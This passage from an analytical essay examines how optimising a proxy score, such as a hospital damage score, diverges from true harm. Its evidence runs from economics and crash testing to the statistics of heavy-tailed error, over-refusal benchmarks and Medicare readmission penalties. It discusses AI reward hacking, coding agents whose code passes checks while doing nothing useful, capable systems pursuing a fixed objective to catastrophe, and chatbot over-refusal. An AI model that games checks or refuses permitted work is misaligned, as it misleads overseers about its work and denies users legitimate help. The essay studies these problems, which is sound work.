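The ward in the table satisfies both conditions. At the start, mobility gets two units of effort and true harm totals 12. With no effort on mobility, lost mobility alone causes 12 units of harm, so any falls or sores push the total above 12. If the hospital guarantees one unit of effort for mobility, Minimal Balance still holds because the best split is still (3, 3, 3). Actual Balance fails because (4, 4, 1), which gives mobility only its guaranteed minimum, results in less true harm than the start.

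Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. Once the first theorem establishes that an attribute falls to its minimum, the claim that people are then worse off is just the condition restated. The dispute is therefore about which cases satisfy the condition, which depends on how bad things would be if an unmeasured harm got as bad as it could. Neth argues that the world as it stands is at least somewhat well-rounded, and that some of what we fail to measure contributes a lot to its value. This is plausible for a ward, where patients would soon be in serious trouble if nobody helped them out of bed, but less plausible for a score that omits only minor annoyances.

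Both of Neth's results also concern the end of the process. He acknowledges that they give no rate of decline, and that a system without enough control over the world may never drive the uncounted attributes to their minimum. A training run that stopped at (3.5, 3.5, 2) would have done the ward nothing but good. (Neth, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, also considers remedies, such as revising the proxy along the way.)

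### What economists found about multitask jobs

Employers have a similar problem when they can measure only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the American controversy over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would focus on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills. Similarly, piece rates in factories can lead workers to produce more at the expense of quality, or to neglect the machines.

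In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks, at a personal cost that depends on all of them. Suppose that tests measure the teaching of basic skills (task 1) without error, but nothing measures the teaching of higher-order thinking (task 2). If the best arrangement has the teacher putting some effort into both, the optimal pay per unit of measured performance is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₂ is how fast the marginal cost of effort on one task rises as the teacher puts more effort into the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of effort on task 2 rises as the teacher does more of it.

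If the tasks compete for the teacher's energy, C₁₂ is positive and α₁ should be less than B₁. For example, if B₁ and B₂ are both 10 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best rate of pay, α₁, is 5, half the value of the extra teaching it rewards. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and α₁ should be more than B₁.

A harm missing from the score is therefore not always a reason to weaken the incentive. If the ward's staff prevent falls by practising walking with patients, the practice also preserves mobility, so training on falls helps with both. But if they keep patients in bed instead, the patients lose mobility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can't represent the first kind of ward, because in it every improvement in an attribute uses up more of a limited resource.

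Holmstrom and Milgrom analyze the case of a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without those. The efficient contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, because any bonus would draw all the contractor's effort towards finishing on time.

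This assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the homeowner asks. The equivalent in AI training would be to leave the measurable harms out of the reward as well. That might be sensible for a model that already behaves acceptably because of earlier training. But a system that starts with random behaviour and receives no reward would learn nothing.

### Is under-investment an equilibrium?

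Wang and Huang (2026) apply this kind of model to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They argue that reward hacking, where a system gets a high measured score without doing what its designers wanted, is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

Their system has a limited budget of effort to spread over N qualities, of which the evaluation covers only K. It behaves as if it were maximising

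Σ w̃ᵢ·gᵢ(eᵢ)

where gᵢ(eᵢ) is the amount of quality i that effort eᵢ produces, with diminishing returns. The effective weight w̃ᵢ is λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers and (1 − λ)wᵢ for one that it doesn't. The designer's true weight is wᵢ, the weight in the reward is rᵢ, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's real aims.

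The unevaluated qualities have the lowest effective weights relative to their true weights, so the system gives them less effort than the best allocation would, though in extreme cases both amounts can be zero. Wang and Huang call this an equilibrium because no other division of effort would do better on the system's own objective.

To apply this model to the ward, we set all the true and reward weights to 1. With λ = 0.75, the efforts are 3.8, 3.8 and 1.4. Mobility gets too little effort, so true harm is 10 when it could be 9, but the patients are still better off than at the start, when it was 12. They end up worse off only if λ is above about 0.90. Like Minimal Balance, Wang and Huang's proposition compares the outcome with the best one available, and an outcome that falls short of the best can still be a large improvement on the starting point.

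They build the argument on five axioms and write that no alignment researcher should deny any of them. It is easy to accept that quality has more than one dimension and that resources are finite, but the other three axioms need more scrutiny.

The axiom of finite evaluation is that an evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has. For most open-ended tasks this is a reasonable guess about what designers manage to measure. But Wang and Huang also apply it to any evaluator that outputs a single number, which they count as covering one dimension (K = 1) however much information goes into it. This confuses the number of outputs with the number of harms that can change the output, which is what K should count. If the ward added lost mobility to its score, the score would still be a single number, and minimising it would lead to (3, 3, 3), the best allocation. Wang and Huang's own formula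 for the system's behaviour also adds K separate rewards into one total.

Another axiom, effective optimisation, requires only that the system's effort respond to the evaluation, but the proof assumes much more. It uses the exact formula for the effective weights, which Wang and Huang introduce separately as a "Behavioral Regularity Assumption", and it assumes that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it. The second assumption excludes wards where walking practice both prevents falls and preserves mobility. Wang and Huang acknowledge that such overlaps weaken the distortion, but maintain that some under-investment persists unless the overlap is perfect. They don't prove this, and it looks false in general. If the score gives falls far too much weight, staff may do too much walking practice, and mobility could then get more effort than is ideal.

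The fifth axiom concerns systems that use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. Each tool adds at least one quality of its own, and some fraction of the pairs of tools add another, such as whether one tool's output is suitable input for the other. If each tool and each pair adds exactly one, 10 tools have 10 + 45 = 55 qualities and 20 tools have 20 + 190 = 210. An evaluation that checks only the individual tools covers 18% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 20. Wang and Huang conclude that coverage tends to zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of that number.

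The arithmetic is correct, but coverage is a count of qualities and doesn't measure the harm they can do. A developer can check the final result for errors without inspecting all 190 pairs, and many of the unchecked pairs may be harmless. Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they suggest a good one, which is to give the same model increasingly large sets of tools and measure whether the unevaluated qualities get worse.

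### Crash tests

In car safety, researchers have measured what happens to harms that a test leaves out. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that crash-tests and rates cars, introduced its moderate overlap test in 1995. In this test, a car travelling at 40 mph hits a deformable barrier with 40% of the width of its front. Most cars got low ratings at first, but eventually almost all earned the top rating, "good".

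The test did track people's safety. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, cites research in which drivers of cars rated good had 74% lower odds of dying in a head-on collision than drivers of cars rated poor. But the test had a gap for crashes that involved only a small part of the car's front. These made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats of cars with good ratings.

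In 2012, IIHS added a small overlap test, in which 25% of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at the same speed. The first 11 cars tested were midsize luxury or near-luxury models. Two earned a good rating, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor (Claims Journal, 2012). *Acura TL Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings in New IIHS Frontal Crash*, in Automotive Fleet, quotes the institute's president, Adrian Lund, as saying that most carmakers designed their vehicles to "ace" the existing frontal tests.

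Carmakers had a commercial reason to care about these ratings. The Volvo S60 was one of the two cars with a good result, and the 158 dealers who gave Cicchino figures for both weeks sold 267 S60s in the week before the announcement and 376 in the week after. Weekly sales vary, but this 41% rise was much larger than the 18% rise for all Volvos. IIHS also required a good or acceptable small overlap rating for its new award, Top Safety Pick+. According to IIHS's *Status Report*, only 13 vehicles qualified at the start of the 2013 award year, and carmakers then steadily improved their results.

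By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these went on to earn a good rating. But the test still struck only the driver's side. For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. One would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the poor one, a Toyota RAV4, the maximum intrusion into the passenger's space was 13 inches more than in the driver-side test, and the door opened. IIHS was partly responsible, because it had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, since every car has a driver and many have no front passenger.

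The engineers also ran a moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both did well. According to Becky Mueller, who led the study, many models sell worldwide, and countries where the driver sits on the right already ran the moderate overlap test on that side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so carmakers didn't have the same incentive to make both sides equally strong. Two cars are a small sample, and some asymmetry is natural because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side. But the RAV4's front structure was visibly different on its two sides, so those supports are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

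These figures are evidence of neglect, but they don't show that passengers became less safe when carmakers reinforced the driver's side. The closest match in the ward is therefore the first step, from (2, 2, 2) to (3.5, 3.5, 2), in which the counted harms improve and the uncounted one doesn't change. Counting the missing crashes also seems to have helped. When the small overlap programme began, about 10% of the vehicles tested earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. By 2023, when IIHS published *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, virtually every vehicle was rated good on both sides. A driver in a car with a good driver-side rating was 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in one with a poor rating. This figure covers all frontal crashes because the crash records don't identify small overlap ones, for which the benefit is probably larger.

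The back seat had a similar problem, because the original moderate overlap test used only a driver dummy. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) describes an updated test with a second dummy behind the driver. All 15 small SUVs tested had good ratings in the original test. In the updated test, two were rated good, one acceptable, three marginal and nine poor. In vehicles from the 2007 model year onwards, belted people in the back had a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than those in the front, although the back had once been safer. Carmakers had added airbags and advanced seat belts to the front but often not to the back. Those improvements are enough to reverse the comparison even if the back seat is no more dangerous than it used to be.

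## Why strong optimisation finds the score's errors

Wrong weights and missing harms would cause trouble even if every measurement were exact, and real measurements contain errors as well. Write

D = T + ε

where T is true harm in the same units as the score D, and ε is the error. The error is negative when the score underestimates the harm. It covers everything that separates D from T, including a bad weight, an uncounted harm or a grader's slip. A system that searches hard for a low D will tend to end up with an option whose ε is very negative.

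### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a care home is choosing among schedules that are all equally harmful. Each schedule's score has a random, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit, so the scores are right on average. But the home picks the schedule with the lowest score, and that score usually underestimates the harm. With three schedules to choose from, the lowest score is on average 0.85 units below the true harm. With 100 schedules the gap is 2.5 units, and with 1,000 it is 3.2 units, although the residents fare the same in every case.

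*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank alternatives by their estimated value. The name seems to come from that paper, according to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. Economists knew of a similar effect in auctions, called the winner's curse. If every bidder's estimate of an item's value is right on average, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it.

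The curse is worse when some options are harder to measure than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The action with the highest estimate is a losing one about nine times in ten. A search for the lowest damage score would likewise favour options whose damage the score measures badly.

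Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy that moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moves the unreliable estimates furthest. As Arbital points out, this assumes that the prior expectations and the estimates of reliability are correct, and a wide enough search will find the places where they aren't. Arbital also applies the argument to gradient methods, which never compare a list of options. If the gradient comes from a faulty estimate, following it amplifies the faults. That seems right, but gradient descent moves through neighbouring settings of a network instead of drawing them at random, so the figures for 100 or 1,000 schedules are a poor guide to how soon it will reach a large error.

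If a score overstates the harm of every option by the same amount, the option with the lowest score is still the least harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to show that an imperfect proxy need not lead to a decline. Problems arise from errors that differ between the options training can reach.

### How much of a low score is real

Let T and ε be independent and normally distributed, and measure both from their averages, so that each has mean zero. Among options with measured damage d, the average true harm is then

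d · Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(ε))

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. An option measured 4 below average has an expected harm only 2 below average, and the error accounts for the rest. The expected improvement is still real, and it grows as the score falls. If both variances are 1, this option has only about a 0.2% chance of being more harmful than average.

The split is even because large deviations are much rarer than moderate ones in a normal distribution. A harm 2 below average with an error of −2 is about 55 times as likely as an average harm with an error of −4.

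A heavy-tailed error, one that takes extreme values far more often than a normal one, changes this. Take an error whose probability density is 2/(π(1 + ε²)²). It also has mean zero and variance 1, so by the usual summary statistics the score is exactly as accurate as before. Now a harm of −5 with an error of −5 is about 18,000 times *less* likely than an average harm with an error of −10. Numerical integration gives the expected harm at each score:

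| Measured damage, below average | Expected harm below average, normal error | Expected harm below average, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a score of 2 below average is slightly better news than in the normal case. Beyond about 3, lower scores go with more harm, and the expected gain shrinks towards nothing. A score of −10 mostly indicates that the measurement failed. (A KL penalty is no cure for this, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show.)

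If harm and error are independent, choosing among options that score below a cut-off cannot do worse on average than choosing at random. For any given error, an option passes only if its true harm is low enough, so the options that pass are no more harmful on average than the rest.

Whether it is reassuring to do no worse than a random choice depends on the pool of options. If the pool consists of small variations on a well-behaved chatbot, a random choice is tolerable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a worse pool. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably just fall over, but a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world to get it. The outcomes that a very capable system can bring about might be far worse on average than the present, so a choice that is no worse than random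 could still do great harm.

### Four ways the link can break

Random error is the simplest of the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. In this mechanism, which they call regressional, selecting for a low score also selects for errors that lower it. A ward that records no falls in March is probably safer than most, and probably also had a lucky month. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, though the normal case shows that it can be harmless.

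An extremal effect occurs when optimisation pushes the score into a range where its old relationship to true harm fails. Sometimes that relationship was only an approximation. Suppose that true harm in a care home is 10 − h + 0.1h², where h is the number of hours a day that residents spend in their chairs. Staff have only seen values of h up to 2, where the straight line 10 − h is accurate to within 0.4, so they use the line as the score. A system that lowers the score to zero keeps residents seated for 10 hours. True harm is then 10, the same as with no sitting, whereas it would have been lowest at 5 hours. In other cases the measurement fails beyond some point, as when an anemometer reads low in winds above its design limit. A toxicity classifier trained only on English could similarly score toxic text too low when a chatbot switches language.

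In causal cases, an intervention changes the relationship. Well-staffed wards have fewer missed safety checks and fewer injuries, so missed checks might seem a good component for a damage score. If a scheduling system makes nurses complete every check by taking them away from patients, the component drops to zero without staffing improving. This can happen even if everyone understood the original relationship correctly. A buyer choosing among finished systems faces regressional and extremal effects, and training can add causal ones because the system acts on the world.

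Adversarial effects involve someone else with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Their subtler model doesn't involve a bounty. For example, a supplier might profit when its chatbots sell food supplements, and know that a hospital will buy the chatbot with the lowest damage score. It offers only chatbots that sell supplements and have scores that are too low, and chatbots that don't sell supplements and have scores that are too high. The hospital picks the lowest score and gets a chatbot that sells supplements.

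The labels are easier to define than to apply. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) classes 2,243 runs of coding agents as extremal because the code passed its checks but was hollow. By the original definitions, many of these runs would fit at least as well under causal effects, where someone raises the metric directly. The distinction matters in practice because a larger sample of ordinary data can reduce random error, but a developer can't learn from it what an intervention will do.

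### Weak, strong and benign

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) base a classification on the difference between the normal and heavy-tailed cases. They model a measure as the goal plus an independent error, then examine how measure and goal correlate among the options with the highest measure. For a damage score, the goal is less harm, and the highest measure corresponds to the lowest D. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation goes to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and strong if the correlation becomes negative, which makes further optimisation harmful.

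The effect of strong optimisation depends on the tails of the distributions. If the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the goal improves for a while and then stays flat. With a power-law error, whose probability density falls only as a power of its size, the goal improves and then falls back to its average before selection.

The fall occurs because, under a power law, the larger an error has to be, the further it tends to exceed that minimum. Suppose the density of errors falls as the fourth power of their size and the cut-off for the measure is 10. An option with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to qualify, while an option with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 9. Among the options that qualify, those with a goal of 0 have the higher average measure, at 15 compared with 14.5, even though they are worse.

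If the goal also follows a power law, and its tail is sufficiently thicker than the error's, stronger optimisation makes the measure more reliable. This is because an exceptionally good score is then more likely to come from an exceptionally good option.

When goal and error are both normal, the correlation among the top options goes to zero, but extremely slowly, and the goal keeps improving. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this benign, and redefines "strong" to mean that the goal falls to its lowest possible value. Under this definition, the uniform goal with a power-law error counts only as weak, because the goal falls back to its average but no lower.

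Their main contribution is to drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. For a damage score in the normal case, let a be the variance of true harm, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. An option measured far below average, at −m, then has an expected harm of

−m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is the familiar half. If the score underestimates the worst harms most, perhaps because the patients who suffer most are least able to complain, then c is negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, an option that scores 4 below average has an expected harm 1 above average. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such cases by assuming that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that a + c is positive, but this assumption may not hold for a real damage score.

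They also construct a case with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. Optimisation then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. With tail exponents of 3 and 5, doubling the cut-off reduces the expected goal to a quarter and a sixteenth respectively. This reverses the pattern for independent errors. This single constructed example shows that a score can't be judged by the thickness of its error's tail alone, but it doesn't establish which pattern is common.

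### Why a high correlation beforehand isn't enough

Developers can check a score before training by comparing it with a better measure of harm on a sample of ordinary outputs. This check is informative in the normal case, because the relationship is a straight line and a positive correlation guarantees that lower scores will continue to go with less harm. In the example with c = −1.5, the check would reveal that D and T have a correlation of −0.35. But the two columns of the table above have very different outcomes despite having the same correlation, 0.71.

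El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how much selection a given correlation between measure and goal can justify. If the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, their rule of thumb is that a correlation of 0.9 justifies selecting roughly the top half of the options, but no smaller share. A correlation of 0.99 justifies selecting the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires 0.99995. If the variables are normal, they estimate that with a correlation of 0.99, measure and goal stay clearly correlated among the selected options until selection reaches about one option in 50 billion. The acceptable amount of optimisation therefore depends mostly on how the goal and the error are distributed, which the correlation doesn't measure.

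The correlation between a score and true harm depends mostly on ordinary options, but strong optimisation selects extreme ones. Suppose true harm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the score matches it exactly for all but one option in 100,000. These exceptions have a harm 10 above average and a score 10 below average. The correlation is still about 0.998. If a developer picks the lowest-scoring of 1,000 random options, the expected harm is 3.1 below average. With 10,000 options it is 2.5 below average, and with 100,000 it is 4.7 above. A preliminary check of 1,000 options would have only a 1% chance of including a bad one.

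El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose user's tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure of satisfaction underestimates this drift but is otherwise correct. Across a wide range of settings, it correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction. Of 100,000 settings they tried, the one that scored highest on the measure gave a true satisfaction of 986, while the best gave 56,539. This toy model shows how a feedback loop can produce a heavy-tailed error from one wrong parameter, though they don't offer it as compelling evidence about real platforms.

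### A score that cannot go below zero

The tail results concern a measure that can rise without limit. Many damage scores stop at zero, because a count of injuries can't be negative, and that might seem to make extreme errors impossible. (A score built from standardised components has no such floor, since a below-average harm gets a negative value.)

The floor limits only how far the score can fall. If D is zero, then T = −ε, so true harm equals whatever the score has missed. A schedule that hurts nobody could score zero, but so could one that causes 50 units of harm that no component counts. Which of the two the system adopts therefore depends on factors other than the score, such as which is easier to reach in training.

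Part of the theory doesn't carry over, because D can't be negative and so the error can never be lower than −T. A harmless option can't have a negative error, while an option with a harm of 50 can have an error as low as −50. If some options are harmless, an error that is independent of the harm can never be negative, so any underestimate means that the error depends on the harm. The guarantee of doing no worse than random then no longer holds. The limits also change meaning, because an optimiser can't keep lowering D indefinitely, and the outcome depends on the average harm among the options that score zero.

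El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a similar case, in which the goal has a long tail but the measure does not. The error's tail is then essentially the goal's tail, so the danger depends mainly on how bad things can actually get. They call this speculative because their theorems assume independence. But they also show that when errors depend on the goal, optimisation can push the expected goal down without limit, even if the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, provided that the error's tail is thickest where the goal is worst.

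Training can favour worse options even when outcomes are bounded and measured without error. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses a choice among 100 options with rewards between 0 and 1, where training favours options whose rewards exceed a threshold. One option reliably earns about 0.9. Raising the threshold helps at first, because that option passes and moderate ones mostly don't. Beyond a point, training starts to favour options with low average but erratic rewards, which occasionally exceed the threshold. A developer who rewards only episodes with almost no damage could get an erratic policy for the same reason.

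### Can anyone locate the breaking point beforehand?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't express their true goal mathematically, so they can't know the distribution of the gap between the goal and the proxy, whose tail determines whether optimisation turns harmful. For general-purpose AI, the authors think the strong regime is a plausible default, since the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves out. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

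The step from "inexpressible" to "unknowable" is weak. People can often recognise a harmed patient without a formula for harm, so a developer can ask experts to examine a sample of outputs and estimate the error directly. But a sample reveals little about the tail. In the example with one bad option in 100,000, expected harm is lowest at around 2,000 options, and that number depends on the frequency of a flaw that a check on 1,000 options would almost certainly miss. This supports a more modest claim, that developers can't locate the breaking point from ordinary data gathered before training unless they make assumptions about the tail.

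The problem is easier to limit during training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, optimising a proxy more strongly either moves the true reward in one direction throughout or produces exactly one turning point. A developer who tracks a good held-out measure could then stop soon after it starts to get worse. But the result depends on those conditions. For a goal with a log-normal error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical results suggest that the goal can rise, fall and rise again, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Stopping at that point also doesn't help if the harm is irreversible or if the held-out measure misses the same things as the score.

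The theorems also don't establish that strong effects are the default. They cover particular families of distributions, and nobody has shown which family describes the errors of a real damage score. Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, outcome-based objective brings about catastrophe, unless the designer supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, limiting capability by the right amount gives good outcomes.

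Both arguments leave a developer needing to know how much optimisation is right. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, but if the breaking point is unknowable, so is the size of the margin. In some cases a developer can bound the damage without knowing the breaking point. If the uncounted harm can't exceed B units, true harm can't exceed D + B plus any other underestimate, however long training lasts. B may be small enough to accept for a scheduling tool on one ward, but it may be impossible to estimate for a general-purpose system.

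### Averaging several scores

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest, but don't test, combining several proxies for the same goal so that their errors partly cancel. In the normal case, this works well if the errors are independent. Averaging four scores, each with an error variance of 1, reduces the error variance to 0.25. An option measured 4 below average then has an expected harm 3.2 below average, compared with 2 below for a single score. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the expected harm is only about 2.5 below average, and no more than 2.7 below even with an unlimited number of scores.

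Heavy-tailed errors weaken the benefit of averaging further, because a single error of −40 among four scores still lowers their average by 10. Taking the median or discarding the lowest score would limit the effect of one such error. Neither helps with a harm that all four scores omit, since every score then has the same error.

Having many components isn't enough to give a composite damage score this benefit. The components measure different harms, so an underestimate of falls doesn't correct an underestimate of distress, and the weighted errors add up in the total. To follow the suggestion, a developer would need several separate measurements of the same harms, preferably from sources whose errors have different causes, such as staff records, interviews with residents and independent inspections.

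## Lowering the score without preventing harm

Many states of the world have a damage score of zero, and only some of them are good. For example, if a developer penalises a chatbot for harmful statements, an empty reply gets the best possible score, although it would earn nothing if the developer rewarded correct answers instead.

Suppose a care home's score is the number of falls on record:

recorded falls = residents × falls per resident × share of falls recorded

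With 40 residents, 0.5 falls each a year and 90% of falls recorded, the score is 18. The home can halve it to 9 by halving the number of falls per resident, by recording only 45% of falls, or by halving the number of residents. Training on the score rewards all three equally. If staff record fewer falls, 20 still happen. If the home takes fewer residents, falls on the premises may drop to 10, but the people it turned away may be falling somewhere else.

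### Doing nothing

A chatbot that replies "I can't help with that" doesn't insult anyone, give false medical advice or leak private data. Whether doing nothing is harmless depends on who else will do the job. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the utility keeps running the grid as before, so the agent is useless but benign. A scheduling system that assigns no nurses to a ward would do harm. A chatbot's refusal is in between, because the user may find the answer elsewhere or give up.

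Researchers measure over-refusal with requests that sound sensitive but are harmless, such as how to kill a computer process. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 prompts from the benchmark OR-Bench and 214 from another, XSTest. A second language model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of responses labeled as either kind of refusal.

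*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 7,664 prompts, most of them from over-refusal benchmarks. It reports that the classic over-refusal suites are close to saturated, meaning that current models rarely refuse the harmless prompts in them. Developers seem to have mostly fixed refusals triggered by an alarming word. But these suites can't show how often models refuse less familiar kinds of harmless requests, and their prompts are public, so developers may have trained on them.

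A raw refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refused the right requests either. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) scores models on 166 requests from 32 categories that usually draw refusals. Higher scores mean fewer refusals, except in three categories, including self-harm, where models get credit for refusing. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode, GPT-4o 17.67 and GPT-5 11.34. A low score could reflect good judgement or excessive caution, depending on how many of the requests deserved an answer.

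Refusals can also do harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified refusals by 16 models across 14 categories of harm. The refusals were generally explicit and strongly moralising, and the models softened them mainly by offering safer alternatives. The paper suggests that such refusals may harm users. This is plausible, but classifying the wording of refusals doesn't show how they affect users.

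An obvious remedy is to penalize the model for not answering. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) adds a separate reward on harmless prompts. This reward averages a reward model's helpfulness score and a language model's judgement of whether the answer is a refusal. The language model is instructed to count a reply as a refusal if it directly declines to answer, with a phrase such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that".

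OpenAI made a broader change in August 2025 with GPT-5. It had previously trained its models to decide from the user's request whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the company's paper on the new method, describes training that judges the answer instead and aims to make the model as helpful as it can be within the safety policy. The reward is the product h·s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each from 0 to 1.

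Suppose someone asks a chemistry question whose answer could help a student or a bomb-maker. A full answer with dangerous details might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a general explanation that omits the dangerous details, with h = 0.6 and s = 1, earns 0.6. A damage score of 1 − s would give both the refusal and the explanation a perfect score of 0.

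OpenAI reported that the new training made answers more helpful and the remaining safety failures less severe, though the company ran these tests itself. Because the score multiplies helpfulness (h) by safety (s), a less safe answer can also score higher if it is more helpful. An answer with h = 0.8 and s = 0.9 scores 0.72, more than the 0.70 for a perfectly safe answer with h = 0.7.

### Moving harm out of the count

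The American government tested a damage score on a large scale when it began to penalise hospitals for readmissions. *Reducing Heart Failure Hospital Readmissions* explains that Medicare, the public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, counts a readmission when a patient enters any hospital within 30 days of leaving one. Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010. It initially covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and the first penalties came in October 2012.

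The economist Atul Gupta (2020), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, gives the formula for the penalty, as a fraction of a hospital's Medicare payments:

penalty = (1/B)·Σ max(0, rₖ − 1)·bₖ

Here rₖ is the hospital's readmissions for condition k relative to the number expected for its patients, bₖ is its Medicare revenue from that condition, and B is its total Medicare revenue. The penalty is a composite damage score weighted by revenue share. If heart failure brings in 5% of the revenue and rₖ is 1.10, it adds 0.5% to the penalty. A hospital can't offset this with a good record on pneumonia, because no component can go below zero.

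Hospitals had a strong financial incentive to avoid readmissions. *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*, Gupta's post for the health-policy institute Penn LDI, estimates that one extra readmission could cost a hospital five to six times the average payment of about $10,000 for a stay. Penalties totaled about $500 million a year.

A hospital could avoid readmissions through better treatment and follow-up. It could also send returning patients home from the emergency department, keep them under observation without admitting them, or delay an admission past the thirtieth day. The formula doesn't count deaths, so a patient who dies at home without returning improves the hospital's figures.

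*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) found that readmission rates fell between 2006 and 2014, from 18.9% to 16.0% for heart attacks, from 23.0% to 21.4% for heart failure and from 17.4% to 16.5% for pneumonia. Adjusted for patients' risk, the rates were flat until the programme was announced and then fell.

The most alarming figures come from *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality* (Ankur Gupta, Allen and colleagues, 2018), which used a registry of 115,245 heart failure patients at 416 hospital sites to compare the years before the programme with the years after penalties began. Risk-adjusted readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0% to 18.4%, while deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. For every thousand patients, that is 16 fewer readmissions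 and 14 more deaths. Deaths within a year rose from 31.3% to 36.3%. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the programme's effects from those of other changes in the same years, and the researchers asked for confirmation of their findings.

Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, allowed for earlier trends by dividing 8.3 million hospital stays from 2005 to 2015 into four periods, two before the program's announcement and two after. Among heart failure patients, deaths within 30 days of discharge were already rising, by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods. They rose by 0.49 points after the announcement and by 0.52 after penalties began. For pneumonia, the three changes were 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44 points. Heart attack deaths fell slightly after the announcement.

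The extra deaths from heart failure and pneumonia occurred mainly among people who weren't readmitted. Hospitals not readmitting patients who needed a bed could explain this pattern, but so could hospitals getting better at keeping very sick patients alive until discharge, which would move some deaths from the hospital to the weeks afterwards. Wadhera and colleagues also counted deaths within 45 days of admission, which includes those in hospital. On that measure, the start of penalties was not significantly associated with higher mortality for any of the three conditions.

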